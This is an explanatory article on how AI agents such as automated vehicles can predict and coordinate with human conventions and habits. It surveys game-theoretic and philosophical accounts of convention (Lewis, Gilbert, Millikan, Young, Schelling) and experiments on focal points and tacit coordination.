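# How AI agents can predict and coordinate with the reflexive behaviour of humans and other agents

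## Coordination problems, conventions and reflexive responses

When two vehicles reach an unmarked junction at the same moment, one has to go first and the other has to wait. People resolve encounters like this many times a day, at junctions and in doorways, usually within a second or two and without speaking. They rely largely on habit and on expecting others to have the same habits. Artificial intelligence (AI) agents, meaning software that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, increasingly take part in such encounters. Automated vehicles, for example, drive among people who still behave as they learned to around human drivers. An agent that treats those people as moving obstacles, or as perfect reasoners, will often be wrong about what they do next.

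### The junction as a game

Junctions of this kind are common enough in Britain that the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, part of the official guide for road users, includes a reminder to look out for "unmarked junctions where nobody has priority". Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, reduces the encounter to a small table. Each driver can go or yield. Suppose the four possible outcomes have these values for the agent:

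| | The other yields | The other goes |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent goes** | 10 (quick passage) | −100 (crash) |
| **The agent yields** | −5 (both wait) | 0 (short delay) |

The numbers are invented, but the order of the outcomes is standard. The economist Robert Sugden (2005), in *Coordination*, ranked the outcomes of a crossroads encounter the same way. If one driver slows down, both get through and the slower one loses a little time. If both slow down, they still have to work out who goes first, which is worse for both. If neither slows down, they collide.

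A *best response* is the choice that does best against what the others are expected to do. If the other driver is certain to yield, the agent's best response is to go, since 10 beats −5. If the other driver is certain to go, the best response is to yield, since 0 beats −100. Now give the other driver the same payoffs. Two combinations are then stable: the agent goes and the other yields, or the other way round. Each is an *equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. A situation with this structure, in which each party's best choice depends on what the other does and more than one combination is stable, is a *coordination game*. (Some textbooks keep that name for games in which both sides want to do the same thing, such as drive on the same side, and call the junction an anti-coordination game. The wider usage is more convenient here.)

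Even a driver who knows every payoff in the table exactly can't tell whether to go, because the payoffs don't determine which of the two equilibria will occur. Each driver prefers to go first, but both prefer either equilibrium to a crash or a standoff.

### Why better planning is not enough

The agent does not know whether the other driver will yield. Let *p* be the probability that the other driver yields. The expected payoff of going is then 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 110*p* − 100, and the expected payoff of yielding is −5*p*. Going is better only when 115*p* exceeds 100, which means *p* must be above about 0.87.

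In a town where drivers yield 95% of the time, going is worth 4.5 and yielding is worth −4.75, so the agent should go. In a town where they yield 60% of the time, going is worth −34 and yielding −3, so it should yield. The vehicle, road and payoffs are the same in both towns. The agent could not work out which town it was in just by using more computing power or a longer planning horizon.

Suppose the agent splits its time evenly between the towns. If it knows only the average, 77.5%, its best plan is to yield everywhere, which earns about −3.9 per encounter, compared with 0.75 if it knows each town's habits. Going in the town where it should yield lowers its payoff by 31 per encounter, while yielding in the town where it should go lowers it by only 9.25.

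Designers may respond to that inequality by making the agent more cautious, but a very cautious agent can wait when it should go. If a crash counts as −*C* instead of −100, the agent should go only when *p* exceeds *C*/(*C* + 15). At *C* = 1,000 the threshold is about 98.5%, so the agent waits even in the town where 95% of drivers are waiting for it, and nearly every encounter there becomes a standoff. Good planning can reduce the problem, for instance by having the vehicle slow early and watch what the other car does, but the information still has to come from the other driver.

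### How a convention settles the matter

If local habit set only how often drivers yield, they would still do badly at the junction. If each driver yields at random with probability 0.87, the other is indifferent between going and yielding. Neither can gain by changing, so this too is an equilibrium. Both wait in about 76% of encounters, both go in nearly 2%, and each driver's average payoff is about −4.3. A driver who always yielded to one who always went would do better, getting 0 every time.

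People do much better when they tie the choice to something both can see. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Right-of-Way* provisions require the driver on the left to yield when two vehicles arrive at an intersection from different highways at about the same time. This makes *p* close to 1 for the driver on the right and close to 0 for the driver on the left. If everyone complies, one driver gets 10 and the other 0, with no crashes or standoffs.

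A *convention* is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, when another regularity would have worked equally well if everybody had expected it. The economist H. Peyton Young defines a convention formally as "an equilibrium that everyone expects" in interactions that have more than one equilibrium. Young notes that without conventions, two drivers who met on a road would have to get out and negotiate which side each should take. The philosopher David Lewis wrote the best-known analysis of conventions. Some conventions grow out of focal points, which are options that people pick because they stand out.

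### Reflexive responses

Most of what drivers do at a junction is a *reflexive response*, a fast response that comes from habit, training or automatic reaction, without deliberation in the moment. Such responses have three sources, and how far an agent can rely on a response in a new place depends on its source.

The first source of reflexive responses is the body. When a child steps off the kerb, a driver brakes before thinking, and there is little reason to expect this to differ between towns. Training can change even this response. Under the Highway Code, a driver whose braking causes a skid should release the pedal, which few frightened people would do untaught. The second source is trained habit. An American driver keeps right even with nobody else on the road, and may drift to the right on the first morning of a holiday in Britain. The third is learned convention that people follow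 without thinking, such as waving another car through. This response is triggered by another person, and a newcomer from the next city may not have learned it.

Habit can also help stabilise the convention itself. In *The Complex Evolution of a Simple Traffic Convention*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2003) simulated 40 drivers on a two-lane ring road, half travelling in each direction. Each driver looked ten zones ahead, took account of which side other cars were using, avoided any car directly in front, and gave some weight to habit, measured by a running tally of the sides it had used before. New drivers replaced any that collided. Across 360 sets of results from randomly chosen settings, the weight on habit accounted for 62% of the variation in how fully the drivers converged on one side. Habit alone never produced convergence, and it mattered less when drivers could see further ahead. The simulated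 drivers were highly simplified and made only one binary choice, so the results show that habit can help stabilise a convention but do not establish that it did so on real roads.

Hodgson and Knudsen define habit as a disposition rather than a run of similar behaviour, and this distinction helps in predicting people. A driver who swerves left around an obstacle still has the habit of keeping right. An agent that extrapolated from the last few seconds of movement would wrongly predict where the driver goes next.

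Trained AI systems respond in fixed ways too. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) uses the standard definition of an agent's *policy* as a function from what it observes to what it does. This function doesn't change after training, so the same observation produces the same action, or the same probabilities over actions. "Reflexive" therefore applies to such policies by extension. The term fits less well when a vehicle's software compares several possible futures before moving, or when a language model works through a problem in text before answering, although both rely on trained components with fixed responses.

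Social scientists also use "reflexive" in a different sense, for predictions that change what they predict. If a radio bulletin forecasts a jam on the ring road, enough drivers may avoid it that no jam forms. Both senses can apply at the junction. Another driver may yield purely from habit, but an agent that predicts this and rolls forward makes the yielding more likely. In that case *p* depends partly on the agent's own behaviour, and the calculation above, which took *p* as given, is only a first approximation. From here on, "reflexive" refers only to fast, undeliberated responses.

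### Conventions, social norms and laws

On the road these three often coincide, so it helps to look at cases where they come apart.

Keeping left in Britain is a convention. It is also official guidance, as rule 160 in the Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, and someone who drove on the right would risk prosecution. But fear of prosecution can't fully explain why drivers keep left. Sugden (2005) observes in *Spontaneous Order* that British drivers often break the laws on seat belts and windscreen wipers but almost always keep left. They have a more immediate reason to do so, which is to avoid oncoming traffic.

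The seat-belt rule is a written law that isn't based on a convention. Motorists don't need to coordinate on wearing belts, because a belt protects its wearer whatever other motorists do.

A *social norm* is a shared expectation about what one ought to do, usually backed by approval or blame. For example, drivers in slow traffic are expected to let cars out of side roads, as the Highway Code advises. A driver who closes the gap instead gains a car's length and perhaps gets an angry look. This small gain distinguishes the norm from a convention, since someone who breaks a convention, for instance by driving on the wrong side of the road, mainly loses by it. Because drivers can gain by breaking the norm, it depends partly on other people's disapproval.

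Custom can also contradict the law. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Vehicle turning left* section requires a driver turning left to yield to any oncoming vehicle close enough to be a hazard. In Pittsburgh, the first driver waiting to turn left often goes ahead of the oncoming traffic, and the oncoming drivers hold back, sometimes with a wave or a flash of the headlights. Locals call this the Pittsburgh left. It is illegal and not everyone likes it, but on a two-lane road it lets the cars queued behind the turning car move.

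In September 2026, Waymo was testing automated vehicles in Pittsburgh with safety drivers at the wheel, according to WPXI's *Waymo’s autonomous vehicles now making their way around Pittsburgh* (2026). An automated vehicle there can obey the statute in all its own turns, but it still has to expect other drivers to follow the custom, because when it sets off straight ahead it may find a car already turning across its path. Predicting a convention is a separate ability from following it, and an agent may need to predict one that it has good reason not to follow.

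### Convention mismatch

A *convention mismatch* is a failure that occurs when two parties follow different conventions, each of which works among its own followers. Lerer and Peysakhovich formally define two conventions as incompatible if combining one party's half of the first with the other party's half of the second does not produce an equilibrium.

One driver at the junction might have learned that the vehicle on the left yields, and the other that the vehicle on the right yields. If the first driver is on the right, both go and crash. If the first driver is on the left, both wait. With the payoffs above and an even chance of each position, the pair average −52.5 per encounter, although each would do perfectly well with drivers who had learned the same rule.

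The meaning of a signal can also vary from place to place. In Pittsburgh, a flash of the headlights can mean "go ahead and turn". Under the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Chapter 33*, drivers may also flash their beams at night to signal that they are overtaking. In Britain, the Highway Code allows drivers to flash their headlights only to show that they are there, and other drivers should never take a flash as an invitation to proceed. A visitor who took it that way could turn in front of a driver who did not intend to stop.

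AI agents can learn mismatched conventions in training. Lerer and Peysakhovich give the example of self-driving cars that learn in a simulator to avoid hitting each other, then drive on the wrong side of the road when deployed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports a small demonstration with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. One copy was trained on American driving rules, which require pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, which require pulling over to the left. A separate model described road scenes to both. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training. This result follows almost directly from the set-up, so it is weak evidence of how often deployed systems would clash, but it illustrates how agents that share a goal can fail because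 they follow different conventions, even if each convention is workable by itself.

A mismatch can last if it doesn't cause collisions. In one run of Hodgson and Knudsen's simulation, 18 of the 40 drivers kept to the opposite side from the rest and dodged oncoming traffic. Since nobody crashed, no new drivers entered and the split became permanent, though a count of accidents alone would not have revealed it.

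Researchers have studied how agents can predict human habits and fit in with them in several ways. Theory explains how conventions arise and persist. In laboratory experiments, people and language models try to match one another without communicating, and simulations show which conventions agents learn in training. Field studies record how road users settle who goes first, and researchers have used that behaviour to model how people react to an agent's own moves. In other experiments, people interact with automated vehicles, or researchers add machines to a group and observe how the people's behaviour changes. Records of robotaxis, automated vehicles that carry paying passengers without a driver, are the most realistic evidence, but researchers have the least control over the conditions.

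## Theories of how conventions arise, hold and are guessed

David Lewis wrote *Convention* (1969) partly to answer an old puzzle about language. People can't have agreed on the meanings of their first words, because they would have needed words to agree. Lewis argued that a convention can exist without an agreement, as long as people face a recurring coordination problem and have compatible expectations about one another.

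### Lewis's analysis

One of Lewis's examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls without warning after three minutes. If both people rang back, they got a busy signal. If both waited, nothing happened. Residents settled into a habit in which the original caller rang back and the other person waited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives payoffs for a cut-off call, with the caller's first in each cell:

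| | Other person waits | Other person rings |
|---|---|---|
| **Caller rings** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Caller waits** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Each person would like the other to pay for the second call, but would rather pay than not talk. As at the junction, both do worse in the equilibrium where they act at random. They average 2/3 each, whereas under the Oberlin habit the one who pays gets 1 and the other gets 2.

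For Lewis, a regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a convention when five conditions hold:

1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. People have roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions.
4. As long as no more than one person deviates, everybody would rather that nobody did.
5. Some other regularity, incompatible with this one, would satisfy condition 4 if people followed it instead.

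The Oberlin habit meets the conditions, though it fits condition 3 only loosely because of the cost of the call. Condition 4 requires more than an equilibrium, because it also concerns what each person wants the other to do. In Oberlin, the person waiting wants the original caller to ring back, and the caller wants the other person to keep waiting. The habit is arbitrary, as condition 5 requires, because having the person who received the call ring back would also have worked.

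Lewis adds that all this must be *common knowledge*: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Coordination can fail without the higher layers. Suppose both people know the Oberlin habit, but the caller wrongly thinks the other person takes her for a visitor who doesn't know it. She expects him to ring, so she waits. He expects her to follow the habit, so he waits too.

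Nobody holds infinitely many beliefs about a phone call, and several critics have attacked this condition. *Common Knowledge and Convention* (Sillari, 2008) argues that Lewis was really describing common *reason to believe*. On that reading, residents only need to share evidence, such as years of calls that resumed in the same way, from which they could work out each layer of belief if they tried. People who act on reflex could easily meet that condition.

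Condition 4 also excludes some rules that look like conventions. At the junction, the driver who yields gets 0 if the other goes and −5 if both wait, so the yielding driver wants the other to go, and the right-of-way rule meets the condition. But suppose the yielding driver could often slip through first when both waited, so that each driver got 2. The yielding driver would then want the other to break the rule by waiting. The rule would still be an equilibrium, because neither driver would gain by breaking it alone, but it would not be a convention in Lewis's sense. Robert Sugden and the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf drop condition 4 because of cases with this structure. An agent that only has to predict drivers can drop it too, because whether the rule counts as a convention doesn't change what people do.

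### Obligation, belief and copying

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objects that none of the five conditions mentions what anyone ought to do, which she thinks is essential to a convention. In one of her examples, hardly anyone in a social circle still sends thank-you notes after dinner parties. Condition 1 therefore fails, yet people would still say the circle has a convention of sending them. On her account, people who share a convention have jointly committed themselves to a rule, and each owes it to the others to follow it. Two friends travelling together have this kind of commitment to keep track of each other, but strangers who happen to share a seat on a train don't, however well each can predict the other.

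Lewis had anticipated the complaint about obligation. He argued that once a convention is in place, each person can see that others expect and want them to conform, and that conforming serves their own interests. People will then tend to reproach anyone who deviates, so conventions usually become norms. Gilbert replies that this tendency is not enough, because rational people could in principle keep up one of Lewis's conventions without thinking that anyone ought to follow it.

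Marmor argues in *On convention* (1996) that Gilbert misunderstands Lewis and that Lewis is closer to the truth, though only about conventions that solve coordination problems. This excludes the rules of chess, which define a game rather than solve a problem that existed before it. In *Social Convention Revisited* (2008), Gilbert accepts that the two accounts are compatible and that neither should be ignored. Both seem to apply to driving. Drivers who have never met can coordinate as Lewis describes, but anger at a queue-jumper looks more like a response to a broken obligation than to a wrong forecast.

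In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri and Sontuoso explain that people prefer to follow a social norm on condition that they believe both that others will follow it and that others think people ought to. These two beliefs conflict in Gilbert's example of thank-you notes. Suppose two commuters each spend some mornings in a queue on a main road and others waiting to join it from a side road. Whoever is on the main road can let the other in or close the gap. If both let the other in, each gets 2. If only one does, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 3. If neither does, each gets 1. Each driver does better by closing the gap, whatever the other does, so there is no coordination problem for a convention to solve.

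Suppose both beliefs are in place, and a driver who closes the gap on a generous driver feels bad enough to lower their payoff by 2. Closing the gap then yields 1 instead of 3, so letting the other driver in becomes the best response to someone who does the same. The norm turns the conflict into a coordination game, with a second equilibrium in which nobody lets anyone in. An agent that counts how often drivers leave gaps learns about the first belief but very little about the second. It could learn more about the second from how people react when a driver closes a gap.

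In *Language Conventions Made Simple*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan (2005) defines a convention as a pattern that people reproduce partly because of the weight of precedent, and she rejects explaining conventions by people's reasons. Reproducing a pattern means that if earlier instances had been different, later ones would have differed in the same way. Using chopsticks or forks counts as a convention. Children also learn from their parents to open a stuck jar with hot water, but that doesn't count, since the method spreads because it works. People may copy to fit in, to play safe, or because nothing else occurs to them.

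Millikan argues that many conventional patterns drift less than repeated copying might suggest, because each new copy has to fit a counterpart. A manufacturer cuts nuts to match existing bolts, and a driver keeps to the side that avoids oncoming cars. Nobody has to think about anyone else's beliefs for this to work.

Millikan's account fits reflexive behaviour best, at least at the moment of acting. An American driver who drifts to the right in Britain knows the local rule, expects everyone to keep left, and badly wants to do the same. Lewis's account doesn't explain the drift, but it is what we would expect if the driver were reproducing an old pattern, as Millikan suggests. The expectations Lewis describes matter more over months and years. They explain why a habit survives, and why people will try to drop it when they learn that everyone else is dropping it too.

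### How a convention arises without design

Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, showed that a population can reach a convention with no common knowledge and only a little rationality. In each round of his model, a few players are drawn at random from a large population. Each sees a sample of others' past choices and usually makes the best response to it, but occasionally makes a mistake or experiments. Early accidents enter later players' samples and influence what they do, until nearly everyone does the same thing. Very rarely, further mistakes can move the population to another convention.

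As mistakes become rarer, the population spends almost all its time in particular conventions. In a game with two players and two options, these are essentially the *risk-dominant* ones. Write *u*(A, B) for a player's payoff from choosing A when the other chooses B. In a symmetric game, A risk-dominates B when

*u*(A, A) − *u*(B, A) > *u*(B, B) − *u*(A, B).

The left side is what a player loses by switching away from A while the other player stays with it, and the right side is the corresponding loss for B. When the condition holds, A is also the better choice against someone who decides by tossing a fair coin.

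The stag hunt, which comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, shows how this can favour the worse convention. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can hunt hares alone. Bokrantz, in an essay on Young's model, uses these payoffs:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 2 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Both prefer the first. But a hunter who switches alone from stag to hare loses 4 − 3 = 1, while one who switches alone from hare to stag loses 2 − 0 = 2, so hare is risk-dominant. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter is more than two-thirds likely to do so.

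Suppose each hunter looks at ten past choices. Four mistakes in that sample are enough to make hare the better choice in a population of stag hunters, but it takes seven to make stag the better choice in a population of hare hunters. If mistakes happen one time in a hundred, the three extra mistakes make a switch from hare to stag roughly a million times rarer than a switch from stag to hare. So the population will spend nearly all its time hunting hares, though everyone would be better off if they all hunted stag.

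This result needs some caution. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites work by Glenn Ellison showing that random errors can take an extremely long time to move a population between conventions, though the wait is shorter when the population can get there by small steps. A real population may therefore still be in the convention it reached first. The same paper cites a proof by James Bergin and Barton Lipman that any stable state can be the long-run winner with suitable error rates. In the example above, suppose stag hunters err only one time in 10,000, perhaps because they have more to lose. Four mistakes among them are then rarer than seven among hare hunters, so stag becomes the long-run winner.

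Sugden raises a different objection to nearly every model of learning from past play. Suppose two newcomers watch ten encounters at a junction, and the car on the right goes first each time. That car might also have been the larger one each time, or the one coming uphill. If one newcomer infers that the car on the right goes first and the other infers that the larger car does, they will clash when they meet with the smaller car on the right. Sugden concludes that people can learn a convention from examples only if they already share a sense of which similarities stand out.

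The philosopher Brian Skyrms disagrees. In his models of signalling, strategies that do well become more common, and chance determines which convention wins. Sugden replies that such models take the agreement about similarities for granted. This is a particular problem for an AI agent, which may notice similarities that no human driver would.

### A convention replaced by decree

Sweden drove on the left until 1967, while neighbouring Norway and Finland drove on the right. In a 1955 referendum, about 83% of voters chose to keep left. Parliament approved the switch to the right anyway in 1963, and after a long publicity campaign the switch took effect at five in the morning on Sunday 3 September 1967. Drivers already on the road stopped shortly before five, crossed to the right-hand side and waited before driving on.

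In Young's model, a population changes convention only after enough people have made the same mistake, and on a road those mistakes would cause head-on collisions. A decree can avoid them by changing everybody's expectations at once. When Sweden switched to driving on the right, each driver had to know about the new rule and be confident that other drivers knew too. A national campaign that announces a single hour for the switch is a good way to produce something close to common knowledge.

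Sweden illustrates Lewis's condition 5. Most voters in the referendum wanted to keep driving on the left, but once everyone else was going to drive on the right, even those who had voted against the change had good reason to do the same. For a while, drivers had to think about what they had previously done by habit. Accidents fell at first, then rose again. The usual explanation for the fall is that drivers were taking extra care, though temporary speed limits probably helped.

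Decrees work less well on informal customs such as the Pittsburgh left, which persists despite being illegal.

### Guessing without a precedent

Sometimes people have to coordinate without any past play to guide them. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a friend in New York if the two couldn't communicate beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station at noon. Thousands of other places and times would have worked equally well, but this combination was a focal point.

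It's less obvious why standing out should be a reason to choose something. Gilbert objects that noticing the station helps only if the friend will go there, and the friend is in the same position. Two families of theory try to explain how people solve this problem.

*Level-k reasoning* starts from instinct. A level-0 player picks whatever stands out, or picks at random if nothing does. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. *Cognitive hierarchy* theory changes one step: each player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. (Off-belief learning, a method of training AI agents, builds up policies through a similar series of levels.)

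In *team reasoning*, which Sugden and the economist Michael Bacharach developed, each player asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what you will do?" Each player works out which combination of choices is best for the pair and then does their part.

The Hi-Lo game shows why a theory of conventions would be useful. Two players each choose High or Low without communicating. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. Almost anyone would choose High, but standard game theory can't explain why. Low is the best response to a player who chooses Low, so both choosing Low is also an equilibrium. High is better only if the other player is more than one-third likely to choose it, and the payoffs alone don't establish that.

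Level-k reasoning supplies the missing probability. If level-0 players pick at random, High is worth 1 on average to a level-1 player and Low only 0.5, so level-1 players choose High, as do players at every higher level. Team reasoners choose High because it is best for both players. Schelling's idea also predicts High if the larger prize stands out. Young's model predicts High in the long run because High is risk-dominant.

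The theories predict different choices if the game is changed in either of two ways. In one version, the Low option appears in bright red, and 80% of level-0 players choose it for that reason. A level-1 player then expects 0.8 from Low and 0.4 from High, and so chooses Low. Every higher level also chooses Low, including under cognitive hierarchy. Team reasoners ignore the colour and choose High.

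In the other version, nothing is red, but a player who chooses High loses 3 if the other chooses Low. Against a partner who chooses at random, High now yields −0.5 on average and Low yields 0.5. Level-k players therefore switch to Low, which is now also risk-dominant, but the pair still does best if both choose High.

| | Original game | Low printed in red | Unmatched High loses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
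| **Equilibrium alone** | Either | Either | Either |
| **Young's model, long run** | High | High | Low |
| **Focal point** | High | Whichever stands out more | Unclear |
| **Level-k reasoning** | High | Low | Low |
| **Team reasoning** | High | High | High, if enough people reason this way |

The qualification in the last cell comes from Bacharach's version of the theory, in which team reasoners allow for the chance that their partner isn't a team reasoner. If people who aren't team reasoners choose Low, aiming for High raises the pair's expected total only when more than five-sixths of people are team reasoners.

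In *Focal points revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) used games with varying losses for a mismatch to distinguish team reasoning from best response to a partner who chooses at random. The results did not fit best response to a random partner. This is evidence against one simple version of level-k reasoning, but not against versions in which level-0 players choose what stands out.

The theories also make different predictions for a game with three options. Players get 10 for matching on either of two indistinguishable options and 9 for matching on the third. With a partner who chooses at random, choosing one of the 10s yields about 3.3 on average and choosing the 9 yields 3. Level-k players therefore choose one of the 10s and match only half the time, for an average of 5. Team reasoners anticipate this, so they choose the 9 and always get it.

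Level-k reasoning looks much worse at the junction than in Hi-Lo, because the drivers at the junction have to do different things. Suppose level-0 drivers yield 90% of the time, which is above the 87% threshold for going, so level 1 goes. Level 2 expects level 1 to go, so it yields, and level 3 goes again. Two level-1 drivers would crash, and two level-2 drivers would both wait. An agent that reasons one step further than the other driver will do well, but one that misjudges the other's level by one step will usually make the same move as the other driver, so they crash or both wait. Choices alternate less in the cognitive hierarchy model, where each level responds to a mix of all the lower levels. With equal numbers at levels 0, 1 and 2, only about 63% of drivers yield, so level 3 yields instead of going.

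### Acting by completing patterns

The theories of guessing all assume that people choose by comparing payoffs, whether their own or the pair's. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) models human decisions without payoffs. In this model, a person acts as if answering a series of questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does someone like me do here? The brain produces the answers, and so the action, by continuing a familiar pattern, much as a language model predicts the next word.

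In this theory, a person first has to recall a rule, as when a learner driver at a junction remembers being told to give way to the right. After enough repetitions, the rule becomes part of the network that completes the patterns. Following it is then reflexive, so the driver doesn't need to recall anything and may not be able to put the rule into words. Leibo and colleagues think people rarely imagine possible futures or other people's thoughts, and do so mainly when a situation is unfamiliar and a lot is at stake.

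One account builds on Millikan's definition of convention with a thought experiment in which "hello" is replaced with "duck duck duck" in all of a person's memories of people greeting each other. The greeting is a convention for that person if they would now say "duck duck duck", and would be more likely to say it the more memories had been changed. An observer can therefore predict what a stranger will do from what others in the same group do. But group behaviour is more fragile than individual behaviour. If a pattern needs ten people and each does their part 95% of the time, it succeeds only about 60% of the time.

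If people complete patterns rather than maximise, an agent that has to predict them should collect examples of how they behave in situations they would regard as similar. A planner that assumes people maximise might estimate how much a driver dislikes crashes and infer that the driver will yield more readily to a heavy lorry, whereas drivers who complete patterns yield to lorries only where they have seen other drivers do it. The agent should expect its predictions to be poor where there are no such examples. Someone meeting a car with an empty driver's seat for the first time, for instance, has to decide what kind of situation it is before any familiar pattern applies.

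This theory is hard to test against its rivals. Leibo and colleagues accept that people respond to incentives, and note that a good enough pattern-completer could imitate a maximiser. They argue mainly that their theory is simpler, because it doesn't require a reward function or an explanation of where preferences come from. But a network that can complete every social pattern is itself a complex assumption. The theory is most persuasive for the routine encounters in which people act fastest, and those make up most of driving.

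### Which convention a group holds

Theory can narrow down what an agent should look for, but it can't identify a particular town's convention. For Lewis, a convention always has an alternative that would have worked, so an agent that knows a town has a convention still doesn't know which one. Risk dominance can't predict which side of the road people drive on, because keeping left and keeping right have the same payoffs. Level-k reasoning works only if someone finds out what level-0 players do, and pattern completion depends on which patterns people have seen.

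An agent that knows the possible conventions can quickly learn from observation which one applies. Take the two towns from the previous section, where drivers yield 95% and 60% of the time, and suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be in either. If it sees five drivers in a row yield, the odds are about ten to one that it is in the first town, and it should go. If a sixth driver doesn't yield, the odds fall to about five to four, and it should wait. This calculation assumes that yielding depends on the town. If it actually depends on the time of day or the size of the other car, the agent should have tracked that instead.

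## Experiments on people who must match without talking

Two people with no past encounters to go by need a focal point. Since the 1950s, researchers have measured how often people find one, mostly by showing them a list of options and rewarding them for choosing the same option as someone they can't talk to.

### Schelling's questions

Thomas Schelling began by putting questions informally to what he calls an "unscientific sample" in a later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980). Only about 40 people answered most of the questions. When they had to match a partner on heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Two of them paired at random would have matched about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins. On a grid of 16 squares, 24 of 41 people ticked the top left corner. When they could write any positive number, two-fifths wrote 1.

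Schelling also gave people maps and asked where they would go to meet a partner who had the same map. If the map showed many houses and one crossroads, they went to the crossroads. If it showed many crossroads and one house, most went to the house. In one such test, eleven people chose the only house, so they all met. Four people each chose a different crossroads. A good meeting place therefore has to be unique as well as noticeable.

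The best-known answer, Grand Central Station, came from people in New Haven, Connecticut, many of them students at Yale. In an interview with Steelman (2005), in *Thomas Schelling*, Schelling explained that most students in New England then attended single-sex colleges. Couples met in New York, and because trains from New England arrived at Grand Central, they waited for each other at its information desk. When Schelling put the question to later students, they "almost never" gave that answer. An agent that relied on the original results to decide where to meet New Yorkers would choose the wrong place.

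Schelling got the idea on a road trip, when he and two college friends lost each other for a while in San Antonio, Texas. Afterwards, each of them worked out separately where they should meet if it happened again in another city, and all three chose the main post office. Every city has one, and any police officer could direct them to it. Three strangers might well have chosen differently, because the friends had each given their mothers a list of cities where they would collect mail, so post offices were already on their minds.

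### Picking and matching

In Schelling's experiment, 36 out of 42 people said "heads", but this doesn't show that they were coordinating, because most people might say "heads" whenever somebody mentions a coin. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested this by asking two groups the same questions. They told 88 people simply to pick an answer, and paid 90 others for giving the same answer as an unknown partner.

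| Question | Most common answer when picking | Most common answer when matching |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads or tails** | Heads, 76% | Heads, 87% |
| **Any colour** | Blue, 39% | Red, 59% |
| **Any positive number** | 7, 11% | 1, 40% |
| **Any day of the year** | 25 December, 6% | 25 December, 44% |
| **Any boy's name** | John, 9% | John, 50% |

People trying to match chose heads about as often as Schelling's respondents had, but most of its lead over tails was already there when people had no need to match. The effect of trying to match is much clearer with dates and names. Hardly anyone chose 25 December when any day would do, but nearly half of those who needed to match chose it, expecting a stranger to do the same.

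The answers for numbers and colours are harder to explain. If people matched by predicting what others would pick, they should have moved towards 7 and blue, but they moved to 1 and red. Mehta and colleagues distinguished *primary salience*, which is whatever comes to mind when people just pick, from *secondary salience*, which is what people expect others to pick. Neither gives an obvious reason for choosing 1. A third possibility, close to team reasoning, is that people look for a rule that would single out one answer if everybody used it, such as "take the first number".

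### The coordination index

The share of people who choose the most popular answer is a poor measure of coordination, because it ignores how the rest divide. Researchers therefore use the *coordination index*, which is the chance that two randomly drawn people chose alike. If *n* people answer and *m* of them choose a given option, the index is

*c* = Σ *m*(*m* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)],

where the sum runs over all the options.

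Suppose ten people split 6, 3 and 1 over three options. Each of the six people who chose the first option matches five others, which gives 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs that match. The other options give 3 × 2 = 6 and 1 × 0 = 0. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs in total, so the index is 36/90, or 0.40.

How good an index of 0.40 is depends on the number of options. Multiplying the index by that number gives a normalised index, which averages 1 when people choose at random. Here it is 1.2, so the ten people matched only a little more often than they would by chance. The normalised index can reach 3 with three options and 5 with five, so it is awkward for comparing questions with different numbers of options. Neither version of the index identifies the option people matched on, and this matters when partners come from different groups.

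### Amsterdam and Nottingham

In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) used the index to find out how people arrive at a match. They ran one set of 14 questions in Amsterdam and another in Nottingham, with about 50 participants. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) later gave the same questions to language models.

Bardsley and colleagues asked participants to "pick" any option they liked, "guess" what somebody else had picked, or "coordinate" by trying to choose the same option as a partner. Comparing the answers distinguishes cognitive hierarchy theory from team reasoning. Under cognitive hierarchy theory, people who want to match should choose what they think others would pick, so "coordinate" answers should resemble "guess" answers or be more concentrated on the most common ones. Team reasoners may instead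 choose an option that hardly anyone would pick, if it stands out from the others.

One question in Amsterdam offered Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, of which only Mannheim isn't a capital. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) report in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* that only 17% of participants guessed that somebody else would pick Mannheim, but 44% chose it when they had to coordinate. In Nottingham the options included Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome. Calais was the odd one out, but 51% guessed that somebody else would pick Paris, and 61% chose Paris when they had to coordinate. The Dutch results therefore fitted team reasoning, and the English ones fitted cognitive hierarchy.

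Both methods worked to some extent. If the remaining answers were spread evenly, two randomly chosen participants would have matched about 27% of the time on the Dutch question and 41% on the English one, compared with 20% by chance. Bardsley and colleagues were impressed that a large majority at each site used a common method, and thought people could work out which kind of reasoning a situation called for.

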